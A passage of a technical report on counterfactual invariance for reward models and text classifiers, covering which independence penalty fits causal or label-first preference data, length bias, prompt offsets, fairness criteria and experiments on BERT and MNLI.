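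For example, suppose readers ignore length and choose 80% of accurate responses and 20% of inaccurate ones. A filter then keeps every long chosen response and every short rejected one, but only a quarter of the rest. The table compares the share of accurate responses in this example with the shares in the two earlier ones.

| Example | Long, short | Chosen: long, short | Rejected: long, short |
|---|---|---|---|
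| Label first | 78%, 42% | 90%, 90% | 30%, 30% |
| Text first, no filter | 50%, 50% | 69%, 86% | 14%, 31% |
| Text first, then a filter; readers ignore length | 68%, 32% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

The filtered dataset resembles the label-first one, even though readers assigned every label after reading a finished text. To choose a condition, the designer therefore needs to know both the causal direction and why the label and the nuisance are associated.

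The exception for filtered data applies only when the association is purely spurious. A designer usually worries about length because judges may reward it, and if they do, the association is not purely spurious. If the data are also filtered, an invariant score need not satisfy either condition. The same is true when judged data have both a common cause and selection, since holding the label fixed closes the path through selection but opens the one through the common cause.

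Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, use applicants to American law schools to explain why selection causes so much trouble. In the general population, birth sex is close to random, so women as a group show roughly what men would have been like had they been born female. Among law school applicants this no longer follows, because some of the men might never have applied if they had been women. Similarly, the long responses that survive a filter may not resemble lengthened versions of the short responses that survived.

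Filters can disturb label-first data too. *Self-Taught Evaluators* removes pairs whose preset label never matches the judging model's verdict. This filter creates the path T_core → S ← T_surface ← Z, and holding the label fixed doesn't block it. If the judging model is biased towards long responses, a short chosen response passes the filter only when its content makes up for its length. The remaining short chosen responses would then be better on average than the long ones, and an invariant score would differ by length within the label.

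| Direction | Why label and nuisance are associated | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Common cause, or selection on label and nuisance | Label-conditional |
| Anticausal | Selection on the text | Neither in general |
| Causal | Nuisance affects the judge, common cause, or both | Marginal |
| Causal | Selection on label and nuisance; purely spurious | Label-conditional |
| Causal | Selection on label and nuisance, and the nuisance affects the judge | Neither in general |
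| Causal | Common cause and selection together | Neither in general |

### A rule for other graphs

Real datasets may match none of these graphs. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a more general rule, built on the idea of a valid adjustment set. This is a set of variables A that lets an analyst work out the effect of an intervention from ordinary data. Writing r(z) for r(T(z)), the set is valid if

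P(r(z)) = Σ_a P(r | A = a, Z = z) P(A = a).

The left side is the distribution of scores that would result from setting the nuisance to z for every text. To compute the right side, the analyst takes only the texts whose nuisance already has the value z, finds the distribution of scores within each group defined by A, and averages over the groups.

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, worked out exactly which sets of variables are valid to adjust for. The set must block every non-causal path from the nuisance to the score, meaning every path that doesn't follow the arrows all the way. It must also exclude every variable, other than the nuisance itself, that lies on a causal path from the nuisance to the score, along with everything that such a variable affects. If a set fails either condition, adjusting for it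 gives the wrong answer in at least one model with the same graph.

Fawkes and Evans prove that an invariant score must satisfy r(T) ⊥ Z | A for every valid adjustment set A. The proof is a chain of equalities. For any score y,

P(r = y | a, z′) = P(r(z′) = y | a, z′) = P(r(z′) = y | a, z) = P(r(z) = y | a, z) = P(r = y | a, z).

The outer steps hold because a text with nuisance value z is T(z). The step that changes the condition from z′ to z uses the adjustment set, since texts in the same group are comparable whatever their nuisance value. The remaining step uses invariance, which makes r(z′) and r(z) equal.

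Fawkes and Evans note that their rule recovers all of Veitch and colleagues' conditions and does not require the nuisance to be discrete. In the anticausal graph with a common cause, the label is a valid adjustment set. In the causal graph without selection, the empty set is valid, which gives marginal independence. The rule also covers the filtered case if the graph splits the text into its three parts, an invariant score has an arrow only from the core, and inclusion is held fixed along with the label.

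The rule also covers the case where the label causes the nuisance, which matters for preference data. In RLCD, for example, the label may affect length (L → Z) as well as the rest of the text. The only non-causal path between length and score then runs through the label, so holding the label fixed blocks that path and gives label-conditional independence.

The prompt probably also affects both length and content. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, and those answers differ in other ways too. This opens a path from the nuisance to the core that does not pass through the label, so the marginal condition no longer follows for judged data. If the prompt is the only such common cause, it is a valid adjustment set, and an invariant score must then have the same distribution at every length among responses to the same prompt.

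An arrow from nuisance to label is harder to handle when the label also causes the text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read clinical notes from several hospitals. The hospital is the nuisance, and it affects both how staff write and how common a diagnosis is. If changing the hospital may also change the diagnosis, an invariant score can't use anything in the note that the diagnosis affected, so the score is useless for predicting the diagnosis. Tan and colleagues instead enforce label-conditional independence, which makes sense if the imagined change of hospital leaves the patient's diagnosis unchanged.

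### From conditions to penalties

An independence condition becomes useful in training once a designer can measure how badly a model violates it. Veitch and colleagues, who also tried this on text classifiers, use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Given distributions P and Q and a class Ω of smooth functions ω, it is the largest difference in averages that any function in the class can find:

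MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of [average of ω under P − average of ω under Q].

With a suitable class of functions, the distance is zero only if P and Q are identical. In practice nobody searches through the functions, because the squared distance can be computed from a kernel k(a, b), a measure of how similar two scores are:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2γ²), in which γ sets how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. Suppose half of the long responses score 1 and half score −1, while every short response scores 0. The averages are equal, but with γ = 1 the squared MMD is about 0.35, so the penalty also picks up a difference in spread.

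For a nuisance with two values, such as short (0) and long (1), the objective for marginal independence is

loss + λ · MMD( P(r(T) | Z = 0), P(r(T) | Z = 1) ).

For label-conditional independence it is

loss + λ · Σ_l MMD( P(r(T) | Z = 0, L = l), P(r(T) | Z = 1, L = l) ),

with one term for chosen responses and one for rejected ones. The constant λ determines how much accuracy on the labels the designer will give up for a smaller violation.

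Length has many values, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins. With ten bins there are 45 distinct comparisons, or 90 if the designer separates chosen from rejected responses.

Splitting the data this finely is a practical problem because training estimates the penalty from small batches. Makar and D'Amour trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. They arranged the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. A batch of 64 images would then contain about two men with pneumonia on average, too few to estimate a distribution reliably.

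Their alternative is to weight each example by P(L)P(Z)/P(L, Z), which makes the label and nuisance independent in the weighted data, and then apply the marginal penalty. In the label-first example above, a long chosen response would get a weight of 0.625 and a short chosen one 2.5. Rare combinations get large weights, so this method can also be unstable.

In the X-ray experiment, a network trained without a penalty did best on test data that resembled the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia changed. The weighted method did better on the test sets least like the training data. The marginal penalty without weights, which is wrong for this graph, suppressed too much of the association between sex and diagnosis.

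All these penalties enforce consequences of invariance, and a model can satisfy them without being invariant.

### When the association changes after training

Invariance is useful for more than passing the tester's check, because the association between label and nuisance often changes once a model is in use. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one hospital supplies notes selected to include many mentions of substance abuse, then later switches to ordinary notes. A model that has learned to recognise that hospital's notes will then overestimate how often they mention substance abuse.

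Veitch and colleagues consider new datasets that are "causally compatible" with the training data. These datasets have the same causal graph and the same overall share of each label, but the common cause may have a different distribution or the filter may follow a different rule.

In the label-first example, guessing "chosen" for accurate responses and "rejected" for the rest is right 80% of the time. Guessing "chosen" only for responses that are both accurate and long does slightly better in the training data, at 83%. But if the association between length and label reverses, so that 20% of chosen and 80% of rejected responses are long, the rule that uses length falls to 47%, while the rule that ignores it stays at 80%.

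Makar and D'Amour prove that this stability is general in the anticausal direction. Let R(l, z) be a model's average loss on texts with label l and nuisance z. Its overall loss, or risk, is

risk = Σ_l P(L = l) Σ_z P(Z = z | L = l) R(l, z).

A causally compatible change alters only P(Z = z | L = l). Label-conditional independence makes R(l, z) the same for every z, so changing those weights has no effect.

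A predictor with stable risk is not much use if that risk is high. Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives conditions under which the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. For squared error or cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for predicting a probability), the best invariant predictor is the average label given the core, E[L | T_core]. The theorem holds when this average doesn't change between the training data and the new data.

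In the anticausal direction, Bayes' rule gives P(L | T_core) ∝ P(T_core | L) P(L). Both P(T_core | L) and the label distribution P(L) are the same in the two datasets, so the prediction P(L | T_core) is also the same. The argument also works for judged data with selection and no common cause if the association is purely spurious, because selection then leaves P(T_core | L) unchanged.

Judged data with a common cause require a stronger assumption. The association must be purely spurious and the core must affect the label additively:

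L = g(T_core) + h(U) + noise,

where the noise averages zero whatever the core. Changing the distribution of U can then only raise or lower all predictions together, and the fixed share of labels rules even that out. Without additivity, the common cause can alter how much the core matters. Suppose experts choose 90% of accurate responses and 10% of inaccurate ones, while novices choose 60% and 40%, and experts' questions tend to get longer answers. Trained on equal numbers of each, the best invariant predictor gives accurate responses a 75% chance of being chosen. If only novices use the system later, the right figure is 60%, even though half of all responses may still be chosen.

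This assumption is hard to believe for preference data, since people who know a subject probably respond more strongly to accuracy in it. Marginal independence still follows from invariance without the assumption, but the designer can no longer be sure that the best invariant reward model for the original readers is also the best for new ones.

Theorem 4.2 leaves open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could do better. Theorem 4.4 shows that when the association is purely spurious, the best invariant predictor is minimax optimal over the causally compatible datasets, meaning that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk across them. In the anticausal direction, where the reasoning is easiest to follow, these datasets include one in which label and nuisance are independent. The nuisance doesn't help predict the label there, so the best invariant predictor, which uses only the core,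 has the lowest possible risk. Since its risk is the same on every dataset in the set, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case risk.

The argument fails if the overlap carries real information. Makar and D'Amour give the example of diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, where the same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult. A predictor that uses the patient's age to interpret the electrocardiogram may do better than an invariant one, however age and illness are associated. Worked examples in long answers may be informative in the same way. If they help users, ignoring them makes predictions worse on every dataset, and a designer who insists on invariance accepts that loss.

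### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Both conditions were familiar in research on fairness before Veitch and colleagues connected them to causal direction. If Z is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, marginal independence becomes demographic parity, which requires a model to make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Label-conditional independence becomes equalized odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome. A lender satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of men and women, and equalized odds if it approves the same share of men and women who would repay, and likewise of those who would not. (For a numerical score, the independence conditions are somewhat stricter, since they compare whole distributions.)

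Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Researchers have long argued about which group fairness criterion to prefer, partly because the criteria generally conflict. The causal graph gives anyone who starts from the counterfactual requirement a reason to choose one.

Anthis and Veitch extend the match to a third criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group (L ⊥ Z | r(T) in the notation used here). They consider three sources of bias. With measurement error, the group affects how an outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution. With selection on the label, group and outcome both affect who enters the dataset. With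 selection on predictors, group and the other inputs affect who enters it.

They simulated each bias in a dataset about income, using an artificial protected class, and measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor departed from each criterion:

| Gap in | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
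| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, the predictor nearly satisfies the criterion that the graph implies and fails the other two. Under measurement error, an auditor testing for equalized odds would have found a gap even though the predictor was fair by construction.

The simulation also compared the predictors' accuracy on unbiased data. With selection on the label, the fair predictor was right 86.6% of the time, matching a predictor trained on unbiased data, while an ordinary predictor was right 85.7% of the time. With measurement error, the fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary predictor and 86.7% for the one trained on unbiased data. Anthis and Veitch prove no guarantee for measurement error, because the true outcomes are missing from the training data.

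Measurement error is a fair description of a reader who judges by quality but is also swayed by length, and it leads to the marginal condition, as in the causal graph above. Anthis and Veitch state that invariance and the corresponding independence condition are equivalent in each case, assuming causal effects never cancel exactly, but choosing a penalty requires only that invariance implies independence.

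*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) lets developers impose demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness as constraints when training a reward model. Calibration could also matter. Suppose readers don't care about length, but a developer discards rambling answers before readers see them, so that inclusion in the data depends on both length and content. An invariant score then need not be independent of length, either marginally or conditional on the label. The developer should check calibration instead, meaning whether responses with the same score are chosen equally often at every length.

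## Applying the conditions to pairs of responses

Veitch and colleagues' conditions apply to one text with one label, but a preference record contains two texts and one verdict. The single-text case comes first because it shows how much damage the wrong condition can do. Calculations and derivations without a named source are original to this report.

### A perfect reward under the wrong penalty

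Suppose quality Q is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), length Z is either 1 (long) or 0 (short), and a reward model's score always equals Q, regardless of Z.

In the first dataset, readers judge finished responses one at a time. Quality and length are independent fair coins, and the chance of approval is

P(L = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5Q + 0.3Z,

which gives the same approval rates as the earlier example of accurate and inaccurate responses. In the second dataset, the label came first, and half of the responses are chosen. A response is good with probability 0.9 if chosen and 0.1 if rejected, and long with probability 0.8 if chosen and 0.2 if rejected. Quality and length are independent given the label.

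The table shows the perfect model's average score for long and short responses.

| Responses compared | Judged: long, short | Label first: long, short |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| Approved or chosen | 0.692, 0.857 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Rejected | 0.143, 0.308 | 0.10, 0.10 |

For example, readers approve 90% of good long responses and 40% of bad long ones, so the share of good responses among approved long ones is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.692. In the label-first data, 80% of long responses are chosen, so the average score of long responses is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.

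Both gaps follow from the graphs. In the judged data, Q → L ← Z, the label is a collider, so conditioning on it makes Q and Z dependent. In the label-first data, Q ← L → Z, the label is a common cause, so Q and Z are dependent unless we condition on it.

With the Gaussian kernel from the previous section and γ = 1, the MMD between two sets of 0/1 scores is about 0.89 times the difference in their averages. The perfect model therefore gets a marginal penalty of 0.43 on the label-first data and a label-conditional penalty of 0.29 on the judged data (0.15 for each label). The correct penalty for each dataset is zero.

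If the penalty doesn't match the causal direction of the data, training can reduce it by giving the model a length bias. On the judged data, adding 0.165 points to every long response makes the average scores of long and short responses equal within each label and cuts the label-conditional penalty from 0.29 to 0.15. On the label-first data, subtracting 0.48 points from every long response cuts the marginal penalty from 0.43 to 0.10.

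### "Chosen" depends on the rival

In most preference data, readers compare two responses instead of approving them singly. Suppose the probability that a reader prefers response A to response B is

0.5 + 0.3(Q_A − Q_B) + 0.15(Z_A − Z_B).

A good short response then beats a bad short one 80% of the time, but beats a good long one only 35% of the time. Whether the good short response is labeled "chosen" depends on the response it is paired with as well as on its own text.

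This makes the label-conditional penalty on judged pairs vary with the rival responses. Suppose quality and length are again independent fair coins among the responses of interest. If every rival is bad and short, 59% of the long winners and 62% of the short winners are good. If every rival is good and long, the figures are 71% and 88%. The gap grows from about 2 percentage points to 16, although the readers' tastes and the reward model are the same in both cases.

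The marginal condition doesn't use the label, so a designer can apply it to judged pairs by pooling all the responses and comparing scores across lengths. A designer can also apply the label-conditional condition to label-first pairs. In RLCD, for instance, "chosen" describes the instruction that produced a response, so the label would still be correct if that response were paired with a different one.

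Designers sometimes use the label-conditional penalty with judged pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a second version of their reward model with separate penalties for chosen and rejected responses because, they say, the practical aim is usually to generate responses like the chosen ones. That may be a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't affect which condition an invariant score satisfies, and their own causal graph implies only the marginal condition.

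### From scores to differences

Since the label describes a comparison, it is natural to state the conditions for comparisons too. Toss a coin to decide which response in a pair to call A and which to call B, and write

Δr = r(A) − r(B) and ΔZ = Z_A − Z_B.

L records whether A was chosen. The coin toss belongs to the analysis, and the order needn't match what the reader saw on screen.

For judged pairs, assume that the cores of the two responses are jointly independent of their two nuisance values. An invariant score depends only on the core, so Δr depends only on the two cores, while ΔZ depends only on the two nuisance values. It follows that

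Δr ⊥ ΔZ.

For label-first pairs, assume the same independence once the label is fixed. The same argument gives

Δr ⊥ ΔZ | L.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of both differences and flips the label, which turns the two conditions into simple checks:

- In judged pairs, the longer response should outscore the shorter one by any given margin as often as it falls short by that margin.
- In label-first pairs, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one should have the same distribution whether the chosen response is longer or shorter.

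The coin toss matters because preference files often list the chosen response first. Every record in such a file has the same label, so anyone who correlates the differences without first randomizing the order unintentionally holds the label fixed. The next table shows the average quality difference, Q_A − Q_B, for each arrangement. The judged rows use the comparison rule above, with quality and length as independent fair coins, and the label-first rows use the probabilities from the second dataset.

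| Pairs | Order | A longer | Same length | A shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judged | Chosen first | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Label first | Random | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Label first | Chosen first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When readers prefer longer responses, a short response that wins is usually much better than its rival, which explains the second row. A perfect reward model would show the same pattern, so the pattern is not a bias against length.

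Differences also help with a problem from the previous section, that the prompt can affect both length and content. Suppose that quality and length are independent among responses to the same prompt, but that some prompts get longer and worse answers than others. In randomly ordered judged pairs, the average of Δr is zero for every prompt, so an invariant score still has an average Δr of zero at every value of ΔZ after pooling. The first check above also still works after pooling, because a mixture of distributions symmetric around zero is itself symmetric around zero.

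However, Δr and ΔZ may not be fully independent. Some prompts may produce responses that differ widely in both quality and length, so large values of ΔZ go with a wider spread of Δr. For pooled judged pairs, it is therefore safer to penalise asymmetry, or the correlation between Δr and ΔZ, than every difference in distribution.

Label-first pairs lack this protection because the chosen response's average lead isn't zero and can vary between prompts along with the difference in length. The designer therefore has to compare pairs within groups of similar prompts.

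### The offset that training leaves free

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding an offset b that depends only on the prompt to the score r doesn't change how well it fits the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the offset also leaves every ranking of responses to the same prompt unchanged. Nor does it affect invariance to response length, because changing a response's length doesn't change its prompt.

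A penalty on raw scores does depend on the offset, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Wang and colleagues' penalty compares raw scores between length bins, pooling all prompts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also uses raw scores in the penalty it adds to the loss, which is the absolute correlation between the reward model's scores and the scores predicted by a second model trained to capture length bias.

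An extreme example shows what can go wrong. Let the length of a response be Z = m + e, where m is the average length for its prompt and e is the response's deviation from that average. Suppose m and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and compare two reward models:

r₁ = e + m and r₂ = e − m.

The first score, r₁, is length. The second, r₂, is uncorrelated with length, because the covariance of e − m and e + m is var(e) − var(m), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent, so r₂ satisfies the marginal condition exactly, and its MMD penalty is zero however the designer chooses the bins. Yet r₁ and r₂ differ by 2m, which depends only on the prompt, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss and both rank every pair of responses to the same prompt by length alone.

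A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn roughly how long answers to that prompt tend to be. It could then satisfy a raw-score penalty by adjusting each prompt's offset while keeping its full preference for longer answers. The same penalty can also wrongly fall on an invariant reward, because if hard questions get long answers and low scores, the reward will correlate with length across prompts.

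Lamparth and colleagues show that when a designer uses linear regression to measure how much a reward relies on length, the pooled slope is a weighted combination of the within-prompt slope and the slope between prompt averages. In the example above, r₂ has a within-prompt slope of 1 and a between-prompt slope of −1, with equal weights, so the pooled slope is zero.

Their experiments suggest that the difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations matters in practice. They re-tested a published calibration method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when the prompts were pooled. Within prompts, the four newer models all ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than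 before calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations, which were stronger than before for the four newer models.

This method adjusts finished scores, so the experiment doesn't directly test a penalty during training. It does show that a pooled statistic can improve while the within-prompt bias gets worse. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction from Fein and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length from long and short responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this correction moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models.

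Real reward models' scores vary considerably between prompts, so a penalty on raw scores can act on that variation. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores from six open reward models, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings of the same responses.

Whether the offset matters after training depends on what the scores are for. When developers use the scores to train an assistant, they usually also penalise it for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

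π_ref(response | prompt) × exp(r/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels out. The cancellation may be less clean in practice, because some implementations divide scores by their standard deviation in each batch. A widely varying offset then shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt.

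The offset matters more when developers use scores to select training data across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing it by subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, where human ratings vary between prompts, this lowered the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% of responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model.

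A penalty on Δr avoids both problems because it constrains only within-prompt differences, not the offset. If scores also need to be comparable across prompts, ratings can supply the missing information. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, training a model to match each prompt's average rating as well as the within-prompt differences raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The model's accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt was slightly lower (75.3% versus 76.1%).

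Comparing differences within pairs doesn't solve every problem with prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best level of conciseness depends on the task, and is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A reward that favoured long stories and short summaries might show no overall correlation between Δr and ΔZ, because the two preferences cancel. The opposite signs that Lamparth and colleagues found on AlpacaEval and GSM8K make this a realistic concern, so designers should check each type of task separately.

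### When better responses are also longer

The derivations above assume that a response's core is independent of its nuisance across the pool of responses or, for label-first data, at least within each label. Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its restrictive causal structures, and this requirement in particular. They write that if the core and the nuisance have a common cause, their procedure is "overly conservative" and discards more information than it needs to.

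Suppose half of the responses in a judged dataset come from a strong model and half from a weak one. The strong model's responses are good 90% of the time and long 75% of the time. For the weak model, the figures are 10% and 25%. Within each model, quality and length are independent, and padding a response never improves it. Even so, 70% of long responses in the dataset are good, compared with 30% of short ones.

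A reward that measures quality perfectly now violates the marginal condition by 0.4 points. Because quality has only two values here, the only invariant score that satisfies the condition is a constant, so any informative score must use length to satisfy it. For instance, Q − 0.4Z has the same average for long and short responses, but it scores a short response higher than an equally good long one.

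If quality were measured in several aspects, the penalty would remove information about some more than others. For example, if knowledgeable writers tend to write more but are no more polite, a score could satisfy the condition and keep its information about politeness, but it would lose information about knowledge.

The remedy is to hold the common cause fixed. In the two-model example, the perfect reward has no length gap within either model's responses, so the designer should apply the marginal penalty to each model's responses separately. Taking differences also works if both responses in a pair come from the same model. It isn't enough if each pair contains one response from each model, because the longer response is then more likely to be the strong model's, and therefore better.

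Often nobody has recorded the common cause, or length itself adds value. Lamparth and colleagues note that length can make an answer more comprehensive and is also connected with hedging and sycophancy. They suggest testing corrections that subtract an estimated length effect by subtracting various fractions of it instead. If some fraction improves the resulting assistant, the full correction was too large, and if none does, the correction was removing useful information. A designer could vary the penalty weight λ in the same way, though either test requires a reliable measure of the assistant's quality.

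### Datasets that mix directions

Each of the two datasets from the start of this section satisfies its own condition, but an equal mix of them satisfies neither. In the mix, the perfect reward averages 0.62 for long responses and 0.38 for short ones, so the marginal condition fails. Among approved or chosen responses, it averages 0.81 for long ones and 0.87 for short ones, and among rejected responses, 0.13 for long ones and 0.19 for short ones, so the label-conditional condition fails.

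The designer can therefore train on all the data together but needs to compute the penalty separately for each source. With w_s as the weight given to source s, such as its share of the data, the objective is

loss + λ · Σ_s w_s · penalty_s,

where penalty_s is the marginal penalty for a judged source and the label-conditional penalty for a label-first one, computed from that source's responses alone.

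The designer can keep the offset out of the penalty by using differences instead, putting judged pairs in random order and label-first pairs in order with the chosen response first. Pairs of unknown origin can contribute to the loss but not to the penalty.

Sources need separate penalties even if they all have the same direction. Suppose that in one label-first source 90% of the chosen responses are good and 80% are long, while in another 50% are good and 20% are long. Suppose also that within each source, long and short chosen responses are equally likely to be good. If the two sources are pooled in equal amounts, 82% of the long chosen responses are good, compared with 58% of the short ones. The source affects both quality and length, so it is another common cause that the designer has to hold fixed.

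HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, combines comparisons that raters judged for helpfulness with others they judged for harmlessness, and the two subsets have different kinds of prompts. A reward model might favour long responses in one subset and short ones in the other, and a penalty computed on the pooled data could miss both biases.

Separate penalties don't make the sources interchangeable, though. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels that apply each criterion to the other subset's prompts. They trained three kinds of reward model on data that paired each criterion only with its own subset's prompts. On the other combinations, all three were right just under 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A length penalty within each subset can't supply the missing information about how someone focused on helpfulness would judge responses to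 harmful requests.

Splitting the penalty also leaves fewer examples for each comparison. In a mixture with the proportions of Olmo 3's Instruct data, a batch of 64 pairs would contain about 31 judged pairs, 31 delta-learning pairs and two or three pairs from longer conversations. The judged pairs would contain 62 responses, or about six in each of ten length bins, and the longer conversations would provide too few responses for a useful estimate. Designers can get larger samples by filling each batch from a single source, or by keeping recent scores from each source and including them in the comparison.

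Having a judge relabel the label-first pairs, so that the whole dataset is causal, doesn't change the texts. If the larger model in a delta-learning dataset writes better and longer responses than the smaller one, quality and length are still associated after relabelling, and the marginal condition still fails. The developer needs to compare responses from the same model, which means holding the original label fixed, because it records which model wrote each response. Holding the judge's label fixed would condition on a collider. The developer should therefore keep the old labels for the penalty and use the new ones for the loss.

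## Experiments on text classifiers

The theory predicts that a penalty will make a classifier less sensitive to a nuisance if it matches the causal structure of the data, and that a mismatched penalty may do nothing or cause harm. Veitch and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this in 2021. They trained many copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict a label from a text, varying only the penalty (marginal or label-conditional) and its weight λ, from 0 to 128. Each batch held 1,024 texts, so even the rarest combination of label and nuisance in their Amazon data appeared about 150 times per batch.

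| Label | Nuisance | Direction, and the reason for it | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of an Amazon review | Suffix on common words | Anticausal: the reviewer writes to explain the rating | Resampling |
| "Helpful" votes for an Amazon review | Sentiment | Causal: readers vote on the text | A vote threshold that depends on sentiment |
| "Clothing" tag of the product in an Amazon review | Sentiment | Anticausal: the kind of product affects the text | Resampling |
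| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | Negation words | Anticausal: annotators wrote a sentence to fit the label | Annotators' habits |

### A nuisance with exact counterfactuals

The star-rating test used an artificial nuisance. Veitch and colleagues took 100,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, kept the first 20 tokens of each, and labelled a review positive if it gave four or five stars. They then tossed a coin for each review to choose one of two meaningless suffixes, which they added to common words such as "the" and "a", so that "the" might become "thexxxxx". Because they had added the suffixes themselves, swapping them gives the exact counterfactual text.

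They resampled the reviews so that half were positive and the suffix agreed with the label only 30% of the time. Guessing the opposite of the label the suffix indicates is therefore correct 70% of the time, so training favors a classifier that uses the suffix.

The trained classifiers were tested by swapping the suffixes in new reviews and counting how often the predicted label changed. The label-conditional penalty, which matches this dataset, reduced the rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The best rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

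As in the earlier label-first examples, even a classifier that ignores the nuisance violates the marginal condition here. A classifier can satisfy the condition only by using the suffix to offset the difference or by discarding information about the rating.

### Sentiment in product reviews

The two tests with real nuisances used sentiment as the nuisance and star rating as its proxy, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. One group of classifiers predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. The other predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which boots typically don't.

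In both training sets, the label was positive for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. For the tags, Veitch and colleagues randomly selected a subset of reviews with these proportions. For helpfulness, they set different vote-count thresholds for positive and negative reviews. This left 157,616 training reviews for the tags and 58,393 for helpfulness.

They then edited test reviews by replacing adjectives from a list of positive words with random ones from a list of negative words, and vice versa. The matching penalty reduced the resulting change in predicted probabilities on both datasets. On the clothing data, however, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the changed adjectives, probably because the classifier used sentiment to come closer to satisfying the marginal condition.

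The adjective swaps are crude. Changing "great boots, but they split within a week" to "awful boots, but they split within a week" leaves much of the sentiment unchanged, and a random replacement may not make sense in context. A classifier could also learn to ignore the listed adjectives but still use sentiment in the rest of the review.

Veitch and colleagues also tested the classifiers without edited texts. They built test sets in which label and sentiment agreed more often than the 30% seen in training. Classifiers without a penalty lost accuracy rapidly as the association reversed, and at 80% agreement the helpfulness classifier did worse than guessing. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy across these shifts but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set, as one would expect from the earlier results on causally compatible datasets.

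### Negation in MNLI

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators received a sentence and a label, then wrote a second sentence to fit the label. Of the four datasets, MNLI is therefore the closest to label-first preference data such as RLCD, though people wrote its sentences instead of a language model. Annotators often used words such as "not" to write contradictions, so negation predicts that label even though nobody introduced the correlation deliberately.

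Veitch and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word, and measured accuracy in the worst group. The label-conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did no better than training without a penalty. When the label-conditional penalty was weighted too heavily, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so worst-group accuracy fell to zero. Among later approaches to the same problem, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%, the best of the methods it compares.

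Worst-group accuracy does not measure invariance, and full invariance to a word like "not" would be a mistake. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the example of a first sentence saying that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but deleting "not" removes the contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call such a word necessary but not sufficient for the label, so a good classifier has to use it in combination with the rest of the sentence.

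They tested the difference on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Removing information about how many words the two sentences share, which is also necessary in this sense, sharply reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Removing information about an irrelevant "!!" that they had added to the data hardly changed accuracy.

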